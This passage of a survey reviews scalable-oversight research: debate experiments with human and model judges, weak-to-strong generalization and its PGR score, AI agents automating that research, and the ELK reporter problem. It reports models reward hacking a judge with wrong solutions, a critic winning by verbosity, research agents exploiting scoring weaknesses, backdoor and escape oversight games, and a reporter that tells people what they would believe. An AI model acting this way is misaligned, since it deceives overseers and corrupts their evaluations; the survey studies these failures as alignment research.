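*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with judges who could not read the story themselves. The 19 participants at New York University, most of them experienced in competitive debating, served as both debaters and judges. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software marked genuine quotations, so debaters could choose a misleading passage but could not invent one, as with the pixels. The judge asked questions and decided when to stop.

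Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for a randomly chosen answer and so is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. The researchers estimated the ceiling on accuracy at 92.5%, because the debaters doubted some of the official answers. Nearly all judges began close to 50%, so debate closed about 80% of the gap between that starting point and the ceiling, and consultancy about 56%.

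The judge's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gave each of the two answers a 50% probability at the start, without continuing, would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so by this measure they did worse after talking to a human consultant than they would have by guessing at the start.

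The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 repeated quotations and seldom engaged with its opponent's points. It was also less able to mislead judges than humans were. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time if the consultant was GPT-4 and 60% of the time if it was a human. When GPT-4 argued for the right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time.

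Three months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, reported that model debaters did help. They used GPT-4-Turbo, generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model without access to the story rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with a limit of 900 words for the whole exchange and a tool that again marked genuine quotations. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. The best model judge was right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time, and 92.5% when it could read the story. For the model, debate closed about 62% of the gap between accuracy without help and accuracy with the story. For people, it closed 86% of the gap if the ceiling is Michael and colleagues' estimate of 92.5%, and nearly all of it if the ceiling is the 89% that readers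 scored in the original QuALITY study.

Khan and colleagues also examined whether better debaters help or mislead the judge. They held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models, and rated them on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win ten games out of eleven. The ratings depended only on whom the judge chose, regardless of who was right. More persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they defended the correct answer, and the judge was more accurate when two copies of a more persuasive debater argued against each other. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate.

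In a later paper, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), arguing for the truth gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave people, perhaps because the models were more persuasive in general. The setting resembles consultancy more than debate, so the result doesn't contradict the tournament, but it too suggests that a capable opponent matters a lot.

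### What changed between the studies

The table gives the accuracy of human judges in the experiments with stories. For the single-turn study, it includes only the questions whose wrong answer tempted both kinds of reader.

| Study | Debaters | Judge's time with the story | Comparison | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single turn | Hired writers | 90 seconds | 73.3% (quotations) | 71.7% |
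| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Hired writers | 5 minutes | 74.8% (quotations) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly competitive debaters | None | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | None | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | None | 78% (consultancy) | 88% |

People wrote the arguments in both the failed experiments and the successful one, so better models can't explain the first success. The actual cause is harder to identify, because Michael and colleagues not only hid the story from the judge but also used more experienced debaters, let the judge ask questions and allowed longer exchanges.

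They also changed the comparison, which may matter most. In 2022 the control group had the quotations and lacked only the arguments, so the experiments measured what arguments add to quotations. A consultant also chooses which quotations the judge sees. In 52% of the mistaken human consultancies, the judge had failed to get a key passage out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could have quoted it. Hidden-story debates may therefore work largely by showing the judge the decisive passage, and showing judges passages had already helped in April 2022. The number of quotations matters less than who chooses them, since debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for consultants.

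Consultancy is also a weak baseline because the consultant defends wrong answers more often than an assistant that people actually consult usually would. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that debate's advantage comes from experiments in which the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time.

The effect of capability is easier to see within a study, where the format stays the same. Khan and colleagues' tournament is the best evidence that debate works better when the debaters are more capable. Comparisons between studies are harder to interpret. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo are similar models, yet debate beat consultancy only with the later one. Michael and colleagues, who used GPT-4, say they may not have put enough work into its instructions. Khan and colleagues tuned their instructions for GPT-4-Turbo, selected among 16 arguments and spent five weeks refining the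 procedure with their judges. GPT-4 was probably capable enough in mid-2023, but researchers had not yet learned how to make it debate well.

### Knowing more and reasoning better

The most serious objection to all these experiments is that the debaters only know more than the judge, while the proposal is meant for systems that also reason better. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both acknowledge this. A judge can usually understand a missing passage from a story once a debater quotes it, but a judge who can see every line of a difficult proof may still be unable to tell which of two systems is right about it.

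The experiments also barely test the mechanism behind the 2018 claim, which is to narrow a large dispute, step by step, to something the judge can check. The prime-counting game needs more than one step to work, but on QuALITY, judges did no better after three rounds than after one.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested the objection in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* by adding tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three hid an article from the judge, and the other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, with one including images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models, three of them weaker, served as judges.

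Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with the judge answering alone, it clearly helped only on tasks with a hidden article, and even there it didn't help the weakest judge. On text tasks without a hidden article, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro and made the weakest judge worse. Stronger debaters improved accuracy only slightly, mainly on the hidden-article tasks. All the judges did best when they could read the article themselves. The large gains on QuALITY therefore seem to depend a good deal on the text being hidden.

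Kenton and colleagues found a more encouraging result when they let the model choose which answer to defend, as it would in practice. Judges believed a consultant about as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. In a debate they were much better at noticing a wrong choice, but they also rejected more correct ones. Catching the stronger model's mistakes matters more for training than average accuracy, which is high anyway if the model is usually right.

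Later work found conditions under which debate helps with reasoning too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave judges the full text of programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. In three of the five pairings of debaters and judge, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. A single critique did as well as a longer exchange, so here too the step-by-step narrowing played no part.

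Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on little-known scientific and technical developments, again without a hidden text. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. Debates between copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while a consultant made no significant difference. Among model judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. Experiments that use a weak model in place of a person may therefore be a poor guide to how people would judge.

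The hidden-text tests still have a use despite this objection, because a supervisor who has no time to read a long document or the full record of what a coding agent did is also missing information. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) applied the same design to claims about COVID-19, with judges who could not see the scientific sources. But a high score on QuALITY supports a narrower claim than the one Irving and colleagues made.

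### Debate as training

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but most of the experiments only instructed finished models to argue. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. In the baseline, the model received a reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. It soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. The solver's reward was the share *r* of the judge's votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was 1 − *r*.

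With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. The two-point gain is small, but avoiding the later decline is more valuable because nobody could tell when to stop training without an answer key.

The method worked only when the critiques were limited in length, and the researchers tested limits of up to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues expect this to be the normal result unless developers restrict the players, which counts against the idea that competition alone favours the truth. But the limit also prevents the critic from explaining complicated errors. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can also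 steer a judge without lying, because a debate can verify the right claim while its framing leads the judge to a slanted reading of the evidence.

### Comparing debate with other methods

Two projects from 2025 tried to score debate and rival methods on the same scale. In one, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured the advantage a truthful system has over a lying one, using 100 school mathematics questions and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The version of their measure used for the results is twice the difference between the probability the judge gives to a truthful system's answer and the probability it gives to a lying system's answer, so the maximum is 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, an unaided judge 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37.

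In terms of probability, a truthful system had an advantage of 68 to 71 points in debate, 62 points with an unaided judge and only 14 to 18 points in consultancy. Debate therefore improved on the unaided judge by less than ten points. A study that compared debate only with consultancy would have reported an improvement of about fifty points.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) compared debate with three games in which a weaker model tries to stop a stronger one. The weaker model looks for a backdoor hidden in code in the first game and tries to keep a fictional AI system from escaping in the second. The third is the party game Mafia. They gave each model an Elo rating in each role and related it to the model's general ability. They then estimated how often supervision would succeed against a system 400 points stronger if models of intermediate strength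 could supervise one another in a chain. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and 9.4% to 13.5% for the other games.

Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who guesses wins half of all debates, while a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. This makes debate seem far ahead, but it covers only about 3% of the distance from guessing to certain success, less than any of the other games.

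Debate may not be the best use of two expert models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models cooperate to reduce their disagreement to a simple point that the judge can check. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average compared with debate.

### Dates and continuity

Debate was proposed in May 2018. The MNIST game already had a dataset, a score and a baseline then, but it involved no language. The first usable score for debates in ordinary language came in April 2022, and the version that hides the story from the judge followed in November 2023. The first sufficiently capable debaters were GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, both from 2023. Researchers took up debate more widely between November 2023 and July 2024, in studies led from New York University, University College London and Google DeepMind.

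People could have debated long stories in 2018, so a lack of capable models does not explain why a scored test in ordinary language took four years, but the lack of a suitable dataset may. Parrish and colleagues worked from a draft of QuALITY and published within four months of its release, which fits the measurability explanation. But few other groups took up the test while its results were negative. Most began after GPT-4, at about the time of the first positive result with human debaters, and the dates are too close together to separate the effect of the model from that of the result.

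Samuel Bowman also provided some of the continuity. He led the 2022 sandwiching experiment and co-authored both studies by Parrish and colleagues, as well as those by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. Of the main studies between 2022 and 2024, only Google DeepMind's July 2024 study did not involve him.

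## Weak-to-strong generalization: small models supervising larger ones

Weak-to-strong generalization trains a more capable model on its supervisor's judgments, errors included, in the hope that the model will do better than the supervisor. Sandwiching and debate instead try to improve the judgments themselves. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong generalization, along with a score for it, in December 2023.

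"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" distinguishes teaching a model something new from eliciting what it already knows. A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned to tell whether code does what a user asked for. The supervisor then only has to indicate which task the model should do, and labels with many errors may be enough for that. But the model may instead learn from those labels to predict what its supervisor would say, a failure the ELK report had described two years earlier.

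To test which of the two happens, Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. They list several advantages of this design. It works with almost any task that has a dataset and any two models of unequal ability, so researchers don't need the most advanced models and can measure how the results change with model size. It needs no human participants, so researchers can revise a method and rerun the experiment without the weeks of preparation that sandwiching requires. A successful method would also be useful immediately, because developers could align a model like GPT-4 with labels from a GPT-3-level model and collect fewer human ratings.

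### Three training runs and one score

Each experiment has three training runs on the same task. Researchers split the training data in half and train the small model, called the weak supervisor, on the first half using the correct answers. The supervisor then labels the second half, usually with a probability such as 0.7 instead of a plain yes or no. In the second run, researchers train a large pretrained model, called the strong student, on those labels. In the third, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers to get the strong ceiling. They test all three models on separate questions and calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student closes.

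*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) gives an ordinary example. The supervisor was GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and the student was Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter Alibaba model. They judged whether proposed answers to science questions were correct. The supervisor's accuracy was 64.7%, the student's was 77.9% and the ceiling was 93.4%. The student gained 13.2 of a possible 28.7 points, a PGR of 46%.

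The score becomes unstable when the gap is small. Suppose the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the student 91% and the ceiling 92%, which gives a PGR of 50%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance in the choice of questions can easily move an accuracy near 90% by a point, and a one-point change in the student's accuracy would move the PGR to 0 or 100%. An error of *e* points in the student's accuracy moves the PGR by *e* divided by the gap, so in the science example, where the gap is larger, a one-point change moves it by only 3.5 points. Errors in the other two accuracies add to the uncertainty. When the gap is zero, the formula divides by zero. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, left four of its 25 datasets out of its results because all three models were nearly perfect on them, which made the gap close to zero.

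### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models that shared GPT-4's general design and training data. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They tested them on three kinds of task:

- 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, converted to yes-or-no questions so that guessing is right half the time
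- chess puzzles, in which the model has to find the best first move
- reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, using OpenAI's own data from training ChatGPT

Reward modelling is the most relevant to alignment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a chatbot to produce replies that a reward model scores highly, so errors in the reward model carry over to the chatbot.

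Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, even with plain training on the weak labels. On the language tasks, the PGR was above 20% even for very weak supervisors, and it rose with the size of the student, often exceeding 50% for the largest ones. In the paper's introduction, the typical figure for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor is about half the gap. But in the detailed results, the median for the most unequal pair is only about 25%, so the usual summary of "about half" somewhat overstates the result for that case.

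Results were worse on chess puzzles. With the smallest supervisors the PGR was close to zero, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Some large students did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. Burns and colleagues improved the chess results with bootstrapping, an old idea in alignment. The supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model, which then labels data for a larger one still. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

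On reward modelling, plain training closed only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training the models first on the chatbot conversations, without the human preferences, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points. Burns and colleagues reached 30% to 40% by also stopping the training at the best moment, but they needed the correct answers to find that moment. They concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably work poorly on models far beyond human ability unless researchers improve it. They did not know why reward modelling was so much harder than the language tasks.

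### The confidence loss

A student trained on weak labels often improves at first and then gets worse, even before it has seen all the data once, because it begins to learn the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points to the final PGR. Since choosing that moment takes correct answers, Burns and colleagues looked for another way to keep the student from copying mistakes. Their most successful method changes the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, to

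*L* = (1 − α) · CE(*f*(*x*), *f*ʷ(*x*)) + α · CE(*f*(*x*), *f̂*(*x*))

For a question *x*, *f*(*x*) is the student's probability that the answer is yes, *f*ʷ(*x*) is the supervisor's, and *f̂*(*x*) is the student's answer rounded to 1 or 0. CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard penalty for a mismatch between two sets of probabilities. The first term pulls the student towards the supervisor's answer, and the second pulls it towards its own current answer. The weight α determines which term matters more.

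The formula amounts to training on a single mixed label, (1 − α)*f*ʷ(*x*) + α*f̂*(*x*). Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.3 and the student leans towards yes, so *f̂*(*x*) is 1. With plain training, the label is 0.3 and the student learns to answer no. With α at 0.75, the label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes more confident in its own answer. Burns and colleagues raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student learned almost entirely from the supervisor early on. The final value was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

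For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. As intended, the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. However, the method slightly harmed smaller students, and it relied on knowing how often each answer is correct. The method adjusted the rounding cutoff so that exactly half of each batch of questions counted as yes, which suited datasets with equal numbers of yes and no answers. Burns and colleagues considered this balancing practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

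The method also assumes that the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor. If it isn't, the loss reinforces the student's errors. This seems to be a real problem, because when Lang and colleagues tried the confidence loss with GPT-2 as supervisor, it raised the PGR on the science questions from 46% to 61% but lowered the PGR on a reading task from 4% to −11%. A negative PGR means the student did worse than its supervisor.

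### Where the analogy may break down

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which a small model supervising a large one may differ from a person supervising a superhuman system.

The first difference between these experiments and the future problem is imitation saliency, or how easily the student can learn to imitate its supervisor's errors. A future system trained on vast amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes. Today's large models have had no comparable training in predicting small models. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although a larger model should be better able to fit any labels. A future system may therefore be much more likely to copy its supervisor than GPT-4 was.

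To see how much the ease of copying matters, the researchers added a sentence to every question that revealed the supervisor's answer and asked the student what it thought. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The test is extreme, because no person will write their answer into every question, but it shows that the main result depends on the supervisor's errors being hard to predict.

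When Burns and colleagues made the supervisors' errors random while keeping the labels equally accurate, students did far better than their supervisors, since random errors have no pattern to learn. When they built a supervisor whose reasoning the student could reproduce exactly, the student hardly improved on it. Human errors follow patterns. People tend to trust confident answers and miss flaws in long arguments, and a capable system could learn to predict such habits.

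The second difference is pretraining leakage. The large models learned from human-written text, which probably included questions and answers much like those in the tests. The knowledge needed for the tests may have been unusually easy to elicit as a result. On seven of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well after seeing five correctly answered examples as after full training. A superhuman system's most important knowledge may instead come from its own trial and error and appear in no human text.

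Burns and colleagues partly addressed this with images. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and their students used DINO, a family of vision models that learn from images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a larger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. Both students outperformed their supervisor, even though their pretraining had used no labels. The larger student had the lower PGR, 42% against 58%, despite being more accurate, because its ceiling was higher.

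Both differences make today's results look too good, so a low PGR is more informative than a high one. A method that succeeds now may still fail under harder conditions, but one that fails even when the student can hardly predict its supervisor's mistakes and has already read similar questions will probably fail under those conditions too.

The researchers' broader plan also assumes that the pretrained model has no long-term goals and does not try to deceive its trainers. As with sandwiching, their experiments do not test this assumption.

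### Replications and theory

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. The supervisor had half a billion parameters, and the student, the version of Llama 3 that Meta released in April 2024, had eight billion. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, so the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's private models.

The confidence loss was less convincing. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was too small to rule out chance. Burns and colleagues had also found little effect at similar model sizes, so this doesn't contradict their original result. EleutherAI also tried training the student on its own corrected labels, two other loss functions and several methods that used the student's internal activations, but none of them helped consistently. EleutherAI suggested that plain training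 may already elicit nearly all of these models' knowledge of the tasks, though it warned that larger models might behave differently.

Theorists meanwhile tried to explain why a student should beat its supervisor at all. One line of work, which began with Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur in 2024 and which *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) surveys, gives a geometric answer. Think of every possible way of answering the questions as a point in space, with similar ways close together. The student can learn only some of them, and these form a region. The supervisor's answers lie outside the region because some of its mistakes are of a kind that the student cannot reproduce. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor. If the correct answers lie inside the region, and the region is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, this point is closer to the correct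 answers than the supervisor is. With errors measured as average squared distances,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between the two

The disagreement is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the supervisor's, so anyone can measure it without knowing the correct answers. If the assumptions held for a real system, people could calculate a minimum improvement even on questions they could not answer themselves. But nobody can confirm that the correct answers are within the student's reach without knowing them, and the set of answers a full language model can reach is not generally convex. The inequality also does not guarantee any improvement for a student that copies its supervisor perfectly, because the disagreement is then zero. This matches what happened when Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into the question.

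Other theoretical work examines when the method fails. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and advises against training the student for too long. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the student's error correlates strongly with a measure of the mismatch between the two models' internal representations of the same inputs. *Discrepancies are Virtue* adds a practical comparison, which PGR omits, with training the large model directly on the correct answers used to train the supervisor. If there are enough of those answers, direct training may work better than weak supervision.

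*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) reports the most pessimistic result. It assumes that a pretrained model contains several hidden "concepts", or ways of answering, and that alignment changes how often the model uses each one. The weak labels point towards the right concept but are biased. Under these assumptions, a student trained on the labels also learns their bias, so some error remains however much data it receives.

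The same is true of a more sophisticated approach called label refinement, in which the strong model reads some weakly labelled examples and then writes new answers. It has to infer from the examples which concept the supervisor meant. If it infers the wrong one 10% of the time, 10% of the new answers come from the wrong concept, and collecting more questions does not change that share. Somerstep and colleagues prove that an idealised procedure would remove this error, but they consider it impractical for real tasks. In their test on school mathematics, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning when it was simply trained on weak models' answers.

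### Alignment or noisy labels

Weak-to-strong training is a special case of learning from unreliable labels, which machine-learning researchers had studied for years as weak supervision. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this and tried several standard remedies for noisy labels, mostly without success. They considered their problem harder because a weak supervisor's errors depend on the question. Random labeling errors are equally common on easy and difficult questions, but a weak supervisor errs most often on the difficult ones, for which people would need the stronger model's help.

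Many follow-up papers discuss superhuman AI in the introduction and then study noisy labels. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), several weak supervisors label the same data and a statistical model combines their opinions. The PGR reached 83% with five supervisors, compared with 51% with one. Like combining the answers of several hired workers, this works best when the supervisors make different mistakes, but people who supervise a superhuman system may share the same blind spots. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) also addresses noisy labels, by studying loss functions meant to make the student less sensitive to wrong ones.

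Lang and colleagues apply techniques from this older field to alignment. They train the large model to estimate whether it can answer a question correctly. If it probably can, they train it on its own answer. Otherwise, they train it on the supervisor's label, adjusted to agree with the labels of similar questions. The table shows the PGR of a Qwen-14B student on three datasets with two supervisors. The first two rows in each group are earlier methods.

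| Supervisor and method | Science questions (SciQ) | Yes-or-no reading (BoolQ) | Commonsense reading (CosmosQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, plain training | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-2, confidence loss | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| GPT-2, selective method | 65% | 15% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B, plain training | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| Qwen-1.8B, confidence loss | 59% | 33% | 21% |
| Qwen-1.8B, selective method | 71% | 41% | 45% |

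The selective method did best in every case, but the results vary far more between datasets than between methods. On the reading task with GPT-2 as supervisor, even the best method left 85% of the gap unclosed. The selective method also needs correct answers on other datasets to train the model to recognise which questions it can answer correctly. People could supply such answers for easy questions, so the requirement is reasonable as long as this ability carries over to questions that people cannot answer. Lang and colleagues found that it carried over to other subjects and to harder questions, but people knew the answers to all of them.

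By 2026 some researchers were using the name for a different problem. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce the computing time needed to train reasoning models. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with checkable answers, measured how this changed its behaviour, and rewarded a larger model for changing in the same direction. In one case the larger model solved 56.7% of the problems in a mathematics competition before this training, while the small one solved 51.3% even after its own. Imitating the small model reduced the larger one's score to about 50%, but copying only the change raised it to 63.1%. The method saved computing time, and the result is useful for deciding what a strong model should learn from a weak one. But the correct answers were available throughout, so the experiment did not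 address the lack of a competent supervisor.

Other work stayed closer to the original question. EleutherAI tested whether the effect was robust and discussed how to verify it without correct answers. Somerstep and colleagues asked whether the main methods could succeed even in principle, and cited 2024 experiments by Yang and colleagues in which weak supervision led to deception. In 2025 Lang, Huang and Li combined weak-to-strong training with debate. The two lines of work differ in what they assume about the supervisor's errors. If the errors are just noise, a better loss function or more supervisors may remove them. The difficult errors for alignment are those that people make systematically and that a capable model can predict.

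### Nine agents and a human baseline

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents. Two of the five authors, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had also worked on the original paper at OpenAI. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, much like the reward modelling on which the original methods had done worst. Some of the test data came from different datasets than the training data.

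Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best method reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then continued for five days, working 800 hours in total. Each ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. The agents did not have the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Their best method reached 0.97, and the work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

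The researchers had given each agent a different but vague direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made slower progress, although they still reached almost three times the human figure. Strict instructions about how to work also held them back. They did better when they could test an idea with little compute before deciding whether to train a model on it. Several of their successes came from directions the researchers had expected to fail.

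One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the supervisor as a source of noise. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of questions, uses Bayes' rule to combine these estimates with the untrained student's predictions, and trains the student on the resulting labels. It then repeats the process with the improved student. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, combines a consistency-based probe of the student's activations with training that rewards the student for giving the same verdict when the two replies swap places. Both methods rely heavily on what the student has already learned, as Burns and colleagues had hoped.

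The agents also exploited weaknesses in the scoring, and the researchers disqualified the entries in which they detected this.

The methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one reached 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human baseline for code. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied on the student's judgments before training, which were much less accurate for code. The researchers allowed some tuning for the new tasks, but no changes to the methods.

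Wen and colleagues then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model, using the company's own training system. The result improved by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it was the noise-based method, which had a PGR of 0.78. Anthropic has therefore not reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out the large model's own preferences because they only asked it to choose between A and B without any reasoning. This single trial cannot settle whether the ideas work at that scale, but it gives no reason to expect that they will.

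In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* extended the approach to failures such as deception and flattery of the user. It also used benchmarks chosen in advance to judge whether a fix had worked.

### What a PGR near 1 establishes

A PGR of 0.97 means that, on this test, the student was nearly as accurate as the same model trained on correct answers. This is a substantial result, since the supervisor was much less accurate and the agents never saw the labels directly. But it is weaker evidence than an ordinary test score, because the agents could submit as many attempts as they wanted. Some attempts do well partly by luck, so choosing the best of many on the same questions inflates the score. The transfer to mathematics and code is better evidence that the methods capture something general, although the transfer to code was much weaker.

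PGR also doesn't depend on which questions the student gets wrong. Suppose the student and the ceiling are both right 90% of the time, so the PGR is 1. The ceiling's errors may be scattered over the hardest questions, while the student's may be concentrated on those where its supervisor is systematically mistaken. The student's errors would then be more dangerous, because its supervisor would approve of them.

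The ceiling is also a limitation. Burns and colleagues describe it as representing everything the strong model knows, but it is only the result of training the model in one way. If that training works badly, a student can reach the ceiling without showing most of what it knows. Comparing several ways of training on correct answers would reduce this problem, but only for tasks whose answers people know.

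A high PGR, like every score that depends on hidden answers, helps researchers choose between methods, but it can't show that the chosen method has worked on questions no person can check. EleutherAI therefore argues that even a student that happens to generalise well needs verification by something more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Sandwiching and debate may supply some of that verification, which is one reason to regard them as complements to weak-to-strong training.

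### Dates and the role of the score

Unlike in the other cases, the proposal for weak-to-strong generalization and its score appeared together, on December 14, 2023. Christiano had written in 2018 about bootstrapping from weaker to stronger systems, and Bowman had suggested in 2022 using small models as stand-ins for people. But neither had proposed this experiment, with its three training runs and single score.

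Models capable enough for a modest version of the experiment had existed for years. Burns and colleagues saw positive results for almost all combinations of supervisor and student, including small ones, and nearly all of their language datasets were available by 2020, so somebody could have run it then. The largest gains did need a model like GPT-4, because the confidence loss worked best when the student was far more capable than its supervisor. But the lack of such a model does not explain why nobody had tried the simpler version.

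Other researchers took up the method almost at once. Guo and colleagues applied it to vision models in February 2024, and *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) appeared in May. New methods kept appearing over the next two years, and theorists were still publishing on the subject in May 2026, in papers such as *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). Sandwiching also had a published score and suitable models, but it attracted few direct successors. A weak-to-strong experiment is far cheaper, since it needs only two downloadable models and a public dataset.

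This makes weak-to-strong generalization the best case so far for the measurability explanation, but the score was not the only attraction, because OpenAI also released its code and offered grants along with the paper. Much of the later work also improved the score without getting closer to the problem the score was meant to represent. Burns and colleagues had asked for experiments with supervisors whose errors are easier to imitate, and for tests of knowledge that never appeared in the training text, but most later methods kept the original design, in which a small model labels questions that people can already answer.

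## Eliciting latent knowledge: from a thought experiment to truth probes

The ELK report of December 2021 examined, purely in theory, how to train a model to report what it knows instead of what its supervisor would say. A year later, other researchers turned a version of the problem into an experiment on public datasets.

### The predictor and the reporter

In the report's diamond example, the AI system operates the vault's many devices, often in combinations too complicated for people to follow. Its core is a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people, which may be the plan with the fake diamond.

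Christiano and colleagues add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on simple situations where they are sure what happened, hoping that it will also answer honestly in situations they cannot follow.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" finds the part of the predictor's computation that represents the diamond and puts it into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers match in training because the people there are always right. If a plan later fools the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. If the training labels did contain human mistakes,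 the simulator would score better than the translator, because it would reproduce them.

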